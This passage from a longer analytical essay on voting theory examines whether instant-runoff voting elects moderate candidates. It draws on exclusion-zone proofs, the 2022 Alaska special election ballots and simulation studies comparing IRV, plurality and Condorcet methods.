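Supporters of IRV usually argue that it improves how candidates campaign, because candidates who need second preferences will be civil to their rivals and seek support beyond their base. Tomlinson and colleagues ask instead whether the counting procedure itself favours moderates, and they give three reasons for leaving candidates' strategy out.

One reason to hold positions fixed is that the results then don't depend on whether candidates can work out the best position to take. Behavioural research suggests that people seldom reason more than a few steps ahead, so a theory that requires every candidate to position optimally may be wrong about most of them. This reason fully supports claims about every set of positions, which need no theory of how candidates behave. It supports averages less well, because drawing candidates at random replaces the assumption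 that they position optimally with the assumption that they ignore both the rule and each other. Tomlinson and colleagues liken their analysis to the lowest level of strategic reasoning, at which players act randomly. Real candidates could easily fall somewhere between random and optimal positioning.

They also argue that holding positions fixed shows how the rules themselves behave. If the voters and candidates are identical and the winners differ, only the count can explain the difference. This is the logic of a controlled experiment, and it's sound, but the result depends on the positions. In the illustration, switching to IRV brings the winner 0.25 closer to the median when D stands at 0.85 and no closer when D stands at 0.55. A full description of what a rule does would therefore list the winner for each set of positions, and any single figure depends on which positions were chosen.

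Finally, they expect their results to provide a foundation for later work on strategy. This is the hardest of the three reasons to dispute. Candidates who are thinking of moving have to compare who would win if they stayed with who would win if they moved, and answering either question means counting votes with positions fixed. Every equilibrium in the previous section came from such counts. But if the results are a foundation for work on strategy, they do not yet predict what happens after a reform.

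### Judging rules by incentives

Atkinson and Ganz take the opposite approach in *Robust Electoral Competition*, a 2024 draft law article. They judge a voting rule by the incentives it gives candidates, and above all by whether it still works when one of the main parties stops trying to win over the median voter.

In their example with seven voters, two candidates start at the median, and then the Right candidate moves away from it, perhaps to please voters in a party primary. Left now wins by five votes to two, and it can move outwards too and still win, as long as it keeps four of the seven votes. A third candidate could stop this by entering at the median and winning. If such a candidate is a real threat, the two parties have to stay near the middle even if nobody enters.

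The threat is real under some voting rules but not others. Suppose 35 per cent of voters are liberals, who rank Left first and the median candidate second, and 40 per cent are conservatives, who rank Right first and the median candidate second. The other 25 per cent are moderates, who rank the median candidate first. Moderates who rank Left second make up 20 per cent of all voters, and those who rank Right second make up 5 per cent.

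- Under plurality, Right wins with 40 per cent.
- Under IRV, the median candidate drops out first and Left beats Right by 55 to 45.
- Under a Condorcet method, the median candidate wins, by 65 to 35 against Left and 60 to 40 against Right.

A fixed-position comparison of these three candidates finds a large difference between plurality and IRV. Atkinson and Ganz find hardly any, because they let the third candidate decide whether to run. Under plurality, a median candidate would lose and cause Right to win, so that candidate has no reason to run. Without that candidate, Left beats Right by the same 55 to 45. Once entry responds to the rule, Left wins under both plurality and IRV, and neither party has to worry about a median candidate, whereas both do under a Condorcet method.

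They do think IRV is better than plurality when a minor candidate who cannot win takes votes from a similar major candidate. In Florida in 2000, Ralph Nader received 97,488 votes and Al Gore lost to George W. Bush by 537. IRV would have transferred Nader's votes, and Gore could have appealed to the centre without fearing losses on the left.

One weakness of this argument is that its result for IRV depends on there being few voters in the middle. With 25 per cent liberals, 40 per cent moderates and 35 per cent conservatives, the median candidate wins under all three rules. Atkinson and Ganz argue that America resembles the first case because average opinion increasingly differs across congressional districts and surveys show less and less overlap between the two parties' supporters. But a district average doesn't show how voters are distributed within the district, and voters can sort themselves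 by party while many remain near the centre.

They also find that members of Congress have moved away from the centre faster than their districts. A one-unit difference in opinion between two districts was associated with a 1.66-unit difference between their members in the Congress that began in 2009, and a 2.06-unit difference in the one that began in 2023. The scales for districts and members are not comparable, so only the increase is meaningful. Most of these elections used plurality throughout, so something other than the voting rule must have driven most of the change. That supports their view that competition for the median voter can weaken. It also suggests that primaries, activists and donors may influence where candidates stand more than the voting rule does, so changing the rule might move candidates less than the theory implies.

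The two approaches reach different conclusions, but both use comparisons with candidate positions held fixed. To assess IRV, Atkinson and Ganz place the third candidate at the median, keep Left and Right where they are, and count the votes. Their argument about incentives starts with a comparison of this kind and adds an assumption about who will enter and how the parties will react.

Anyone who uses fixed positions to recommend a rule must show that candidates' responses will be small, that they will push the winner in the same direction as the change of rule does, or that the result for the new rule holds wherever candidates end up. An argument from incentives requires showing that candidates notice the incentives, are free to act on them, and will move far enough to change who wins.

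### Recounting Alaska's ballots

Real ballots seem to avoid these assumptions, because they record how people ranked real candidates. The best-known American example is the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives, the state's first election to use IRV. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), about 190,000 people voted. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin.

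Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the rankings from the published ballot records:

| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | None | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | None | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
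| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | None | 23,747 |

IRV eliminated Begich, who had the fewest first choices, with 53,810 to Palin's 58,973 and Peltola's 75,799. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, since in head-to-head comparisons he beats Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

The finding is secure, even though 56,309 voters ranked only one candidate. Only the 21,272 ballots that ranked Palin alone could change it, because they don't count for either Begich or Peltola. Peltola would have overcome Begich's lead of 8,408 only if about 70 per cent of those voters preferred her. Among Palin's supporters who did rank a second candidate, 90 per cent chose Begich.

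The ballots also fit the spatial model quite well. If the candidates were on a line with Begich in the middle, no voter would rank him last. Only 6 per cent of the voters who ranked a second choice ranked him last. But the rankings can't show how far apart the candidates were, or how close any of them was to the median voter.

Recounting the ballots is simple for rules that use the same rankings. Peltola wins under both plurality and IRV, so with these ballots, replacing one with the other has no direct effect. A Condorcet method elects Begich, and so does Borda, because his votes across the head-to-head contests add up to the highest total.

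Approval voting is harder to assess, because a ranking doesn't show whether a voter would also have approved of their second choice. In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) calculates that Begich could have received 53,810 to 135,266 votes, Peltola 75,799 to 94,918 and Palin 58,973 to 90,671, so any of the three could have won. If the same share of each candidate's supporters with a second choice had approved of that choice, Begich would have overtaken Peltola once the share passed about 35 per cent, or 1.25 approvals per ballot overall. Voters in three-candidate approval primaries in St. Louis approved 1.1 or 1.2 candidates on average, so Clelland thinks Peltola would probably still have won. This conclusion has a small margin for error and relies on local non-partisan elections in another state.

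All of these recounts keep the same three candidates, who were on the ballot under rules Alaska had just adopted. As Reilly, Lublin and Wright explain in *Alaska's New Electoral System*, the state introduced IRV together with a primary open to all parties, from which the top four candidates advance. (The fourth candidate in 2022, the independent Al Gross, withdrew.) Under the old system of closed party primaries followed by a plurality election, Begich and Palin would have competed for a single Republican nomination. On the 2022 ballots, Begich would have beaten Peltola head to head, and Palin would have lost to her. So Peltola's lead on first choices doesn't show that she would have won under the old system.

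Begich might not have won if Alaska had adopted a Condorcet method, even though he was the Condorcet winner. Gross might have stayed in the race, other moderates might have entered, and all the candidates would have had reasons to campaign differently. Graham-Squire and McCune give an example of the odd incentives under IRV. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Peltola would have lost the seat by winning over those voters, although supporters of IRV expect it to reward candidates who reach out to their rivals' voters.

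Even critics who care most about incentives rely on the recount. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, cite this election as a sign that IRV may fail to elect the most preferred candidate. One clear case is good evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. When Graham-Squire and McCune wrote, they knew of only one other American IRV election in which the Condorcet winner had lost, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Such cases may be rare because IRV usually treats broadly acceptable candidates well, or because those candidates expect to be eliminated in the first round and seldom run. A recount can't distinguish between these explanations because people who never ran are not on the ballots.

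## Results that hold wherever the candidates stand

Unlike ballots from past elections, a theorem about every possible set of candidates covers people who didn't run. Tomlinson and colleagues proved such a theorem for IRV, based on exclusion zones. It is a looser counterpart to Black's theorem for Condorcet methods.

### What an exclusion zone guarantees

For a given rule and electorate, an exclusion zone is a set of positions that must contain the winner if it contains any candidate, however many candidates stand outside it and however ties are broken. The whole line is always an exclusion zone, but a trivial one, so what matters is how small a zone can be.

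In a later paper, Tomlinson and colleagues show that, for any two zones of the same rule, one contains the other. If each contained a position that the other lacked, a two-candidate election between those positions would need two winners. So there is always one smallest zone. To find it, they use the principle that if x is in a zone, and a candidate at y can win some election with a candidate at x, then y must also be in the zone.

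For Condorcet methods on a line, the smallest zone is the median alone. If voters are symmetric around the median, every interval centred on it is also a zone.

### IRV with evenly spread voters

When voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone for IRV. The proof tracks the IRV count as candidates are eliminated.

1. Candidates drop out one at a time. If somebody starts inside the interval, then either all the outsiders drop out first and an insider wins, or at some point a single insider, at x, faces one or more outsiders.
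2. Suppose there are outsiders on both sides. The insider's neighbours then stand to the left of 1/6 and to the right of 5/6, more than 2/3 apart. With evenly spread voters, a candidate's share is half the gap between the neighbours, so the insider has more than 1/3.
3. At least three candidates remain, so the smallest share is at most 1/3. It can't be the insider's, and an outsider drops out.
4. This repeats until the remaining outsiders are all on one side, say the left. The midpoint between x and the nearest of them is to the left of 1/2, because x is at most 5/6 and the outsider is below 1/6. The insider has a majority and wins.

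The same steps work for any wider interval centred on 1/2, so when nobody stands between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV elects the most central candidate.

No narrower interval centred on 1/2 is a zone. If candidates stand at c, 1/2 and 1 − c, with c slightly above 1/6, the central candidate gets 1/2 − c of the vote, which is less than a third, and each of the others gets 1/4 + c/2, which is more than a third. With c = 0.2, for example, the shares are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The central candidate is eliminated, and the winner stands at c or 1 − c, outside any interval centred on 1/2 that excludes c.

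No smaller set of any shape works. A candidate at 1/2 beats a candidate anywhere else in a two-way vote, so 1/2 belongs to every zone. With candidates at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, each has exactly a third of the vote. If the tie is broken against the centre candidate, either of the others can win, so 1/6 and 5/6 also belong to every zone. A candidate anywhere between 1/6 and 5/6 beats one at 1/6 in a two-way vote, so every position in between belongs too.

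Even with this guarantee, IRV can elect candidates far from the median. If we measure positions as percentiles of the electorate, candidates in the outer sixth on each side can't win when anyone stands between them. But a candidate at the 17th percentile can still win when another stands exactly at the median and a third at the 83rd percentile. A Condorcet method would elect the median candidate in that race.

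### Plurality with the same voters

Plurality doesn't have even this guarantee. With candidates at 0.15, 0.75 and 0.85, only the one at 0.75 is inside IRV's zone. That candidate wins under IRV, with 0.55 of the vote after the one at 0.85 is eliminated. Under plurality the shares are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so the candidate at 0.15 wins. For every other interval centred on 1/2 that stops short of 0 and 1, a similar set of three candidates has a plurality winner outside the interval despite a candidate inside it.

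With more candidates, plurality can elect somebody at almost any position. Tomlinson and colleagues start from any set of candidates, choose one who is not at 0 or 1, and add rivals until the chosen one wins. They place the rivals so that the chosen candidate has a wide gap and everybody else is crowded. For example, suppose candidates stand at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and at every 0.08 from 0.28 to 1. The candidate at 0.1 wins with 0.10 of the vote. The one at 0.2 has 0.09 and nobody else has more than 0.08. Eight of these thirteen candidates stand between 1/6 and 5/6, so under IRV one of those eight would win.

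This construction works for any electorate with a continuous distribution and some voters everywhere between the ends. It shows a possible result under plurality rather than a typical one, and thirteen candidates are unlikely to be placed this way. The example with three candidates is more realistic, because it only requires two candidates to split one side of the electorate.

### Other symmetric electorates

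The proof for IRV depends on one number, the share of the last insider when outsiders press in from both sides. For other electorates we can calculate that share from F, where F(x) is again the share of voters at or to the left of x. Suppose voters are symmetric around 1/2, the proposed zone runs from c to 1 − c, and outsiders stand almost at its edges. An insider at x then has

F((x + 1 − c)/2) − F((x + c)/2).

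If this is more than 1/3 for every x from c to 1/2, the interval is an exclusion zone. The right half follows by symmetry.

The insider's weakest position depends on how voters are distributed. If voters become denser towards the centre, the insider is weakest at the edge of the zone, and the condition holds as long as no more than a sixth of voters lie to the left of c. If voters thin out towards the centre, the insider is weakest at the centre, and the condition is F(1/4 + c/2) ≤ 1/3. With evenly spread voters, both versions give c = 1/6.

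The table applies these conditions to four invented electorates. In each, the density of voters is either constant or changes at a steady rate between the ends and the centre.

| Where the voters are | Share to the left of 1/4 | Exclusion zone under IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Most at the centre, none at the ends | 0.125 | 0.289 to 0.711 |
| Evenly spread | 0.250 | 0.167 to 0.833 |
| Three times as dense at the ends as at the centre | 0.313 | 0.043 to 0.957 |
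| Most at the ends, none at the centre | 0.375 | Only the whole line |

(For the top row, the smallest zone may be narrower still, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

IRV's protection for moderates therefore shrinks as the electorate polarises, and it vanishes when more than a third of voters lie to the left of 1/4. Suppose the candidates are at 0, 1/2 and 1. The central candidate gets the votes between the midpoints, 1/4 and 3/4. If more than a third of voters are to the left of 1/4, then by symmetry more than a third are to the right of 3/4, so the central candidate has less than a third and is eliminated.

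Past that threshold, the guarantee reverses. In the last electorate in the table, if at least one candidate stands at or to the left of 0.423 and at least one at or to the right of 0.577, nobody between those points can win. The last candidate remaining on the left gets every voter up to 0.211, who make up a third of the electorate, plus a few more. The last on the right does equally well. As long as anybody remains in the middle, neither of these two can have the smallest share, so everyone in the middle drops out first.

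The polarised electorate used earlier for A, B, C and D, with F(x) = (2/π) arcsin √x, has exactly a third of its voters to the left of 1/4. This is the threshold, where IRV has no guarantee, and in that example IRV elected A at 0.2 instead of C at 0.4.

Whether a real electorate is past the threshold depends partly on how we measure distance. On a percentile scale, a quarter of voters always lie to the left of 1/4, so the reversal never happens. It can happen on a survey scale if enough respondents choose the outer answers. The theorem also assumes that voters are distributed symmetrically. Tomlinson and colleagues expect the same squeezing argument to produce zones for asymmetric electorates, but with more complicated formulas.

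### Up to four candidates, and five

Exclusion zones describe each rule separately, but Tomlinson and colleagues also compare IRV and plurality directly on the same set of candidates. They prove that with symmetric voters, at most four candidates and no ties, the IRV winner is never further from the centre than the plurality winner.

Suppose instead that P wins under plurality, I wins under IRV, and P is closer to the centre than I. With symmetric voters, P would beat I in a two-way vote, so I can win under IRV only if P is eliminated before the final count. But P starts with the most first choices, so P can't be eliminated first. With three candidates, the third is therefore eliminated and P then beats I, which contradicts the assumption that I wins under IRV.

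With four candidates, suppose the other two are E and F, and E drops out first. P must drop out next, so I and F must both overtake P with votes transferred from E. Votes transfer only to neighbours on the line, so E must stand between I and F, with P to one side of all three. Apart from mirror images, this leaves two possible orders.

- P, I, E, F. P is at the end of the line and closer to the centre than I. P therefore has more than half the vote from the start and wins under IRV.
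- P, F, E, I. F stands between P and I, so F is also closer to the centre than I. F beats I in the final count.

Either way I loses, which contradicts the assumption.

With five candidates the result fails. Put them at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with evenly spread voters:

| Position | First count | After 1 drops out | After 0.01 drops out | After 0.5 drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.105 | – | – |
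| 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

The central candidate wins under plurality. IRV first eliminates the two candidates at the ends and transfers their votes to the candidates next to them. The central candidate gains no votes and is eliminated third. The remaining two candidates tie, and each is 0.3 from the centre. Plurality does better here because the extreme candidates take votes from the central candidate's rivals, and IRV returns those votes to the rivals.

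Because of the exclusion zone, both possible winners must be between 1/6 and 5/6. When voters are evenly spread and there is a candidate at the centre, IRV can never elect anyone more than a third of the line from the centre, however many candidates stand.

These results build on an older one. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, assumed only that preferences are single-peaked, with no symmetry and no distances. They proved that with up to four candidates, if plurality elects the median voter's favourite, so does IRV. Their proof for four candidates goes by how many first choices that favourite has, assuming that nobody has a majority:

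| The favourite's place on first choices | Plurality | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wins | Wins |
| Second | Loses | Wins unless a transfer pushes the favourite into last place of three |
| Third | Loses | Can win if transfers help |
| Fourth | Loses | Loses |

This result applies to far more electorates than the later theorem, but it is less informative when plurality elects someone other than the median voter's favourite. It then shows that IRV might elect that favourite, but not that IRV's winner will be at least as moderate as plurality's. The later theorem proves the second claim, but it has to assume symmetry, because otherwise the more central of two candidates might not win a two-way vote.

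Grofman and Feld also found that with five candidates, IRV can elect a less moderate candidate than plurality does. In their example, candidates stand at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91 on a scale from 0 to 100. The central candidate wins under plurality with 21 per cent, ahead of two rivals with 20.5 each, but under IRV is eliminated after the outer two. It has therefore been known for two decades that the claim that IRV is always at least as moderating as plurality holds only for fields of up to four candidates.

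They mainly wanted to recommend the Coombs rule, which they prove always elects the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked and voters are sincere. If there are candidates on both sides of the median voter's favourite, nobody ranks that favourite last. If all the others are on one side, a majority ranks the furthest of them last, so the median voter's favourite is never eliminated. They also test the rule on ballots from five American Psychological Association elections. Earlier researchers had filled in the incomplete rankings in two ways, which gives ten counts. Coombs elected the Condorcet winner in all ten, IRV in eight and plurality in five. Ten counts from five elections are too few to establish rates, but the order of the three rules matches the theory.

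### More than one dimension

The guarantee disappears when a second issue is added, because outsiders can then squeeze a central candidate from every direction rather than from only the two sides of a line. In the later paper, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that IRV has no exclusion zone except the whole space when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box. This holds whether voters measure distance in a straight line or by adding up the differences on each issue.

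Their proof links a series of elections. The centre of a square beats every other position in a two-way vote, so it belongs to every zone. If someone else can win an election in which the centre stands, that position belongs too. So does any position that can win against that one, and so on. If the chain reaches a corner, every zone must be the whole square, because a corner never does better than a tie in a two-way vote, and any position can therefore win against it. For a square with sides of length 1, four elections are enough:

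| First to drop out | That candidate's share | Other candidates | A possible winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.16 | (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.1) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.30 | (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.32 | (0, 0.18), (0, 0.82) | (0, 0.82) |
| (0, 0.82) | 0.317 | (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The theorem holds even for a long, thin rectangle that is almost a line, although the chain then needs more elections. The strict guarantee therefore fails even when a second issue matters only slightly.

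The chain consists of four separate elections, and a candidate at a corner wins only the last, in which nobody stands near the centre. The proof doesn't show that a corner candidate could win with somebody at the centre, or how often any of these outcomes would occur, so we can't conclude from it that IRV readily elects extremists when there are two issues.

Some irregular spaces have zones. The paper's example is a long, narrow strip of voters with a large cluster at one end, containing about 61 per cent of voters, and a small cluster at the other. Voters are polarised on one issue and mostly moderate on the other, and they measure their distance from a candidate by adding their differences on the two issues. The zone is everything except the far end with the small cluster, because the last remaining candidate inside it always gets every vote from the large cluster. This zone has little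 to do with moderation, since it includes the larger group's extreme position. It is still unknown whether any connected space with more than one dimension has a zone when voters use straight-line distance.

Tomlinson and colleagues also list approval voting, Borda, Coombs and top-two runoffs as rules whose zones on a line remain to be worked out. The Coombs case is already settled, because Grofman and Feld proved that Coombs always elects the Condorcet winner on a line, and any rule that does so has the median as its smallest zone.

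### Friendship networks

The definition of a zone requires only a measure of distance, so it also applies to networks. Everyone in the network is a voter, some are also candidates, and voters prefer candidates who are fewer links away. Tomlinson and colleagues imagine a vote for class president in which pupils back their closest friends. They used records of which pupils spend time together at 56 middle schools in New Jersey, whose networks each had 110 to 844 pupils.

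Checking whether a set of people is a zone is computationally hard, because the number of possible sets of candidates grows exponentially. The researchers therefore looked for approximate zones, where a member wins at least 99 per cent of the randomly chosen elections in which any member stands. Their algorithm found probable approximate zones in 33 of the 56 networks and proved that the other 23 have no zone smaller than the whole school. After they reran the calculation behind one implausible result, the zones contained 95 per cent of pupils on average. The pupils left out were mostly on the fringe of the network, though sometimes a zone excluded an entire group of friends.

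So zones can occur in settings other than a line, but in these networks they rule out very few people. The elections were hypothetical, and friendship may be a poor proxy for political agreement.

### What candidates can still decide

A zone guarantees a moderate winner only if at least one moderate runs. If the only candidates are at 0.1 and 0.95, IRV elects the one at 0.1, which does not violate the theorem. Tomlinson and colleagues leave open how candidates who understood the zone would behave.

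If voters are evenly spread and candidates want to win and can stand wherever they like, the winner in every positioning equilibrium under IRV comes from the zone between 1/6 and 5/6. If all the candidates were outside the zone, any who was losing or tied could move to the centre, become the only candidate inside it and win, so those positions can't be an equilibrium. But if party primaries or their own convictions hold the candidates at 0.1 and 0.95, the winner can come from inside the zone only if a new candidate stands there, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

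Voters can also undo the guarantee by leaving candidates unranked, because the last insider then doesn't get some of the votes that the proof relies on. If everybody ranks just one candidate, IRV is the same as plurality, and the candidate at 0.15 beats those at 0.75 and 0.85. Condorcet methods also lost most of their advantage over IRV in electing moderates when McCune and colleagues added unranked candidates, abstention and mistaken views of candidates' positions to their simulations.

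Even with complete rankings, a zone doesn't determine which of the insiders wins, and the winner can depend on candidates who have no chance of winning. Suppose two candidates stand at 0.45 and 0.6. The one at 0.45 wins with 0.525 of the vote. If a third enters at 0.1, outside the zone, the first-choice shares become 0.275 for the newcomer, 0.25 for the candidate at 0.45 and 0.475 for the one at 0.6. The candidate at 0.45 is eliminated, and the one at 0.6 wins with 0.65. The newcomer's entry on the far left has moved the winner to the right. A candidate who foresaw this and cared about policy would stay out, but one who wanted publicity might still run.

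## Averages over randomly drawn candidates

Analysts estimate how often a voting rule fails to elect the most central candidate by drawing many sets of candidates at random and averaging the results, usually with a computer simulation. Exclusion zones don't show this frequency.

### How a simulation works

A simulated election has five steps:

1. Draw the voters' positions from a chosen distribution.
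2. Draw the candidates' positions, from the same distribution or a different one.
3. Fill in each voter's ballot, usually by ranking the candidates from nearest to furthest.
4. Count the ballots under each rule.
5. Score each winner.

The analyst repeats this thousands of times and averages the scores for each rule.

The usual score is Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which a rule elects that candidate. Another score is social-utility efficiency, which depends on how much voters like the winner on average. A rule scores 100 per cent if it always elects the best-liked candidate, and 0 if it does no better than a random choice. A third score is the winner's distance from the median voter.

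Some simulations leave out positions. In an "impartial culture", each voter is equally likely to have any ranking of the candidates. Such an electorate has no moderates or extremists, so these simulations are of little use for studying how a rule treats them.

### Three candidates on a line

With three candidates and evenly spread voters, no simulation is needed. Tomlinson and colleagues work out exactly how likely the winner is to be at each position when the candidates are also drawn evenly from 0 to 1. They treat the three positions as the coordinates of a point in a cube. For a given left-to-right order, each candidate's vote share is a simple sum of positions, so the points at which a particular candidate wins fill a solid with flat faces. The areas of slices through these solids give the probability density of the winner's position, x. The right half of the line mirrors the left:

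| Rule | Range of x | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 to 1/3 | x²/2 + 4x |
| Plurality | 1/3 to 1/2 | −13x² + 13x − 3/2 |
| IRV | 0 to 1/6 | 12x² |
| IRV | 1/6 to 1/4 | 48x² − 12x + 1 |
| IRV | 1/4 to 1/3 | −48x² + 36x − 5 |
| IRV | 1/3 to 1/2 | −12x² + 12x − 1 |

The first IRV formula follows from the exclusion zone. A candidate at x < 1/6 can win only if both rivals are even further from the centre. Each rival is that far out with probability 2x, so the probability that both are is 4x². Any of the three candidates could be the one at x, so the density is 12x².

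From these densities, Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that the variance of the winner's position is 23/540 under plurality and 25/864 under IRV, so plurality's is 1.472 times as large. The same assumptions also yield the other figures in this table:

| Rule | Variance of winner's position | Chance that the winner is outside 1/6 to 5/6 | Condorcet efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.0426 | 11.3% | 61.1% |
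| IRV | 0.0289 | 3.7% | 80.6% |
| Any Condorcet method | 0.0250 | 3.7% | 100% |

By variance, replacing plurality with IRV achieves more than three-quarters of what a Condorcet method would.

The difference between plurality and IRV grows with the number of candidates. Under IRV, the winner is outside the zone only if every candidate is, and with five candidates the probability of that is 1 in 243. Under plurality, the winner's position approaches a uniform distribution as the number of candidates grows, so a winner near the end of the line becomes about as likely as one near the middle.

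To prove this, Tomlinson and colleagues place the voters and candidates around a circle. No point on a circle is special, so the plurality winner is equally likely to be anywhere. Cutting the circle and straightening it into a line changes the vote shares of only the candidates next to the cut, and with many candidates this almost never changes who wins. The winner is a candidate who happens to have wide gaps on both sides. The winning share is close to (ln n + ln ln n)/(2n), where n is one more than the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, that is about 3 per cent of the vote.

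Few elections have close to 100 candidates, so the three-candidate figures are a better guide to real contests. But those figures depend on the candidates being as widely spread as the voters.

### Bunched candidates

Suppose the voters stay where they are but the three candidates are drawn uniformly from 0.45 to 0.55. The middle candidate now gets at most 0.05 of the vote and loses under both plurality and IRV. The two candidates farther from the median are equally likely to be on the same side of it or on opposite sides. If they are on opposite sides, the candidate closest to the median is between them and loses. If they are on the same side, the closest candidate wins a majority. Both rules therefore have a Condorcet efficiency of exactly 50 per cent, and IRV no longer has its 20-point lead over plurality.

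Relative dispersion is the standard deviation of candidates' positions divided by that of voters' positions. It was 1 in the first case and is 0.1 here.

Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, simulated elections with four candidates and four issues at several levels of dispersion. Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, reports that they drew each voter's position on the first issue from a bell curve, added random noise to get the position on the second, added more noise for the third, and so on. This made a voter's opinions on different issues related. They generated candidates in the same way, but with a low, medium or high variance.

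Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* gives these Condorcet efficiencies for 1,000 voters, in per cent:

| Rule | Impartial culture | Low dispersion | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| IRV | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

IRV has the highest efficiency in an impartial culture but falls to 32 per cent when candidates are bunched near the centre. These figures come from a secondary table in Accurate Democracy, and only part of it has independent support, since Hayes reports the same figures for Borda and plurality but omits IRV and Coombs. The two sources also disagree about the low-dispersion case, where Hayes gives a variance of 0.04 and Accurate Democracy a dispersion of 0.4. We would expect IRV's efficiency to fall from the example on a line, but the exact figures are less certain.

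Accurate Democracy also reports who won when candidates were bunched. Plurality elected the candidate furthest from the centre in 38 per cent of elections and the nearest in 23 per cent, slightly less often than a random draw would have elected the nearest. IRV elected the furthest in only 5 per cent, but it elected the other three about equally often.

With 21 voters instead of 1,000, IRV's efficiency in the low-dispersion case was 72 per cent. The centre of such a small electorate varies from one draw to the next and probably often lies to one side of all the bunched candidates. When it does, the candidate nearest the centre also gets the first choices of voters on that side.

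Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, varied the number of issues and the correlation between them as well as the dispersion. These are the Condorcet efficiencies that Accurate Democracy reports for five candidates and uncorrelated issues:

| Rule | Two issues, dispersion 1 | Two issues, dispersion 0.5 | Four issues, dispersion 1 | Four issues, dispersion 0.5 |
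|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 95 | 90 | 97 | 94 |
| Borda | 89 | 86 | 92 | 88 |
| IRV | 83 | 38 | 97 | 72 |
| Approval | 81 | 75 | 84 | 82 |
| Top-two runoff | 79 | 39 | 96 | 62 |
| Plurality | 61 | 27 | 81 | 42 |

The spread of the candidates affects the ranking of the rules as well as their scores. With two issues, IRV is slightly ahead of approval voting when candidates are as spread out as voters, but far behind when they are half as spread out. With four issues, the same reduction in spread moves IRV from level with Coombs to fourth place. IRV also does better on average with four issues than with two, although its guarantee against extreme winners holds only with one issue.

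Accurate Democracy also reports that Merrill found IRV less efficient in polarised electorates and with more candidates, but more efficient when voters are less sure where the candidates stand. The open-source library *Election Simulator 3000* includes code that reproduces Merrill's graph for electorates without positions.

Social-utility efficiency falls even more sharply. With two correlated issues and a dispersion of 0.5, Merrill's figures are 97 per cent for Borda, 96 for approval, 40 for IRV and −1 for plurality, so plurality did slightly worse than choosing a candidate at random.

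These percentages can exaggerate how much a rule's failures matter, because both kinds of efficiency compare the winner only with the other candidates. When candidates are close together, the worst may be almost as good as the best. In the example with candidates between 0.45 and 0.55, both rules fail to elect the Condorcet winner half the time, yet no winner is more than 0.05 from the median. With candidates spread across the whole line, efficiency is higher, but a bad choice is much worse for voters. The winner's distance from the median is therefore the more useful score for an analyst who cares about policy.

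### Electorates built from surveys

Atkinson and colleagues measured this distance in simulated electorates for every American state, based on a survey of more than 50,000 people. According to McCune and colleagues, Atkinson's team divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five sections, with strong Democrats at one end, strong Republicans at the other and people who leaned to neither party in the middle. The team ran 100,000 elections per state. In each one, they picked four voters at random to be the candidates, matching the number of finalists in Alaska's top-four system, and every voter ranked all four by distance.

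IRV winners were further from the median voter than Condorcet winners in most states, especially the most polarised ones. Given Black's theorem, IRV winners could at best have been equally close, so the new information is the size of the gap.

McCune and colleagues doubt that strong partisans are always extreme, or that people who reject both parties are always centrists. That is why they built their three-peaked electorates from the liberal–conservative scale instead. They also made a version with two peaks by moving self-described moderates who identified with a party towards its side. They then changed how voters behave. In their four-candidate elections, they tried these changes:

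- **Short ballots by distance:** voters rank only candidates within 0.26 of themselves.
- **Short ballots at random:** 34 per cent of voters rank one candidate and 20 per cent rank two.
- **Abstention:** voters stay at home if no candidate is within 0.14.
- **Noise:** each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter across all states, for four candidates and two-peaked electorates. The last column shows how much further IRV winners are from the median voter than Condorcet winners are.

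| Voters' behaviour | Condorcet | IRV | Plurality | IRV compared with Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, ranks all four and knows their positions | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.197 | +41% |
| Short ballots by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.197 | +3% |
| Short ballots at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.197 | +18% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.203 | +30% |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.212 | +40% |
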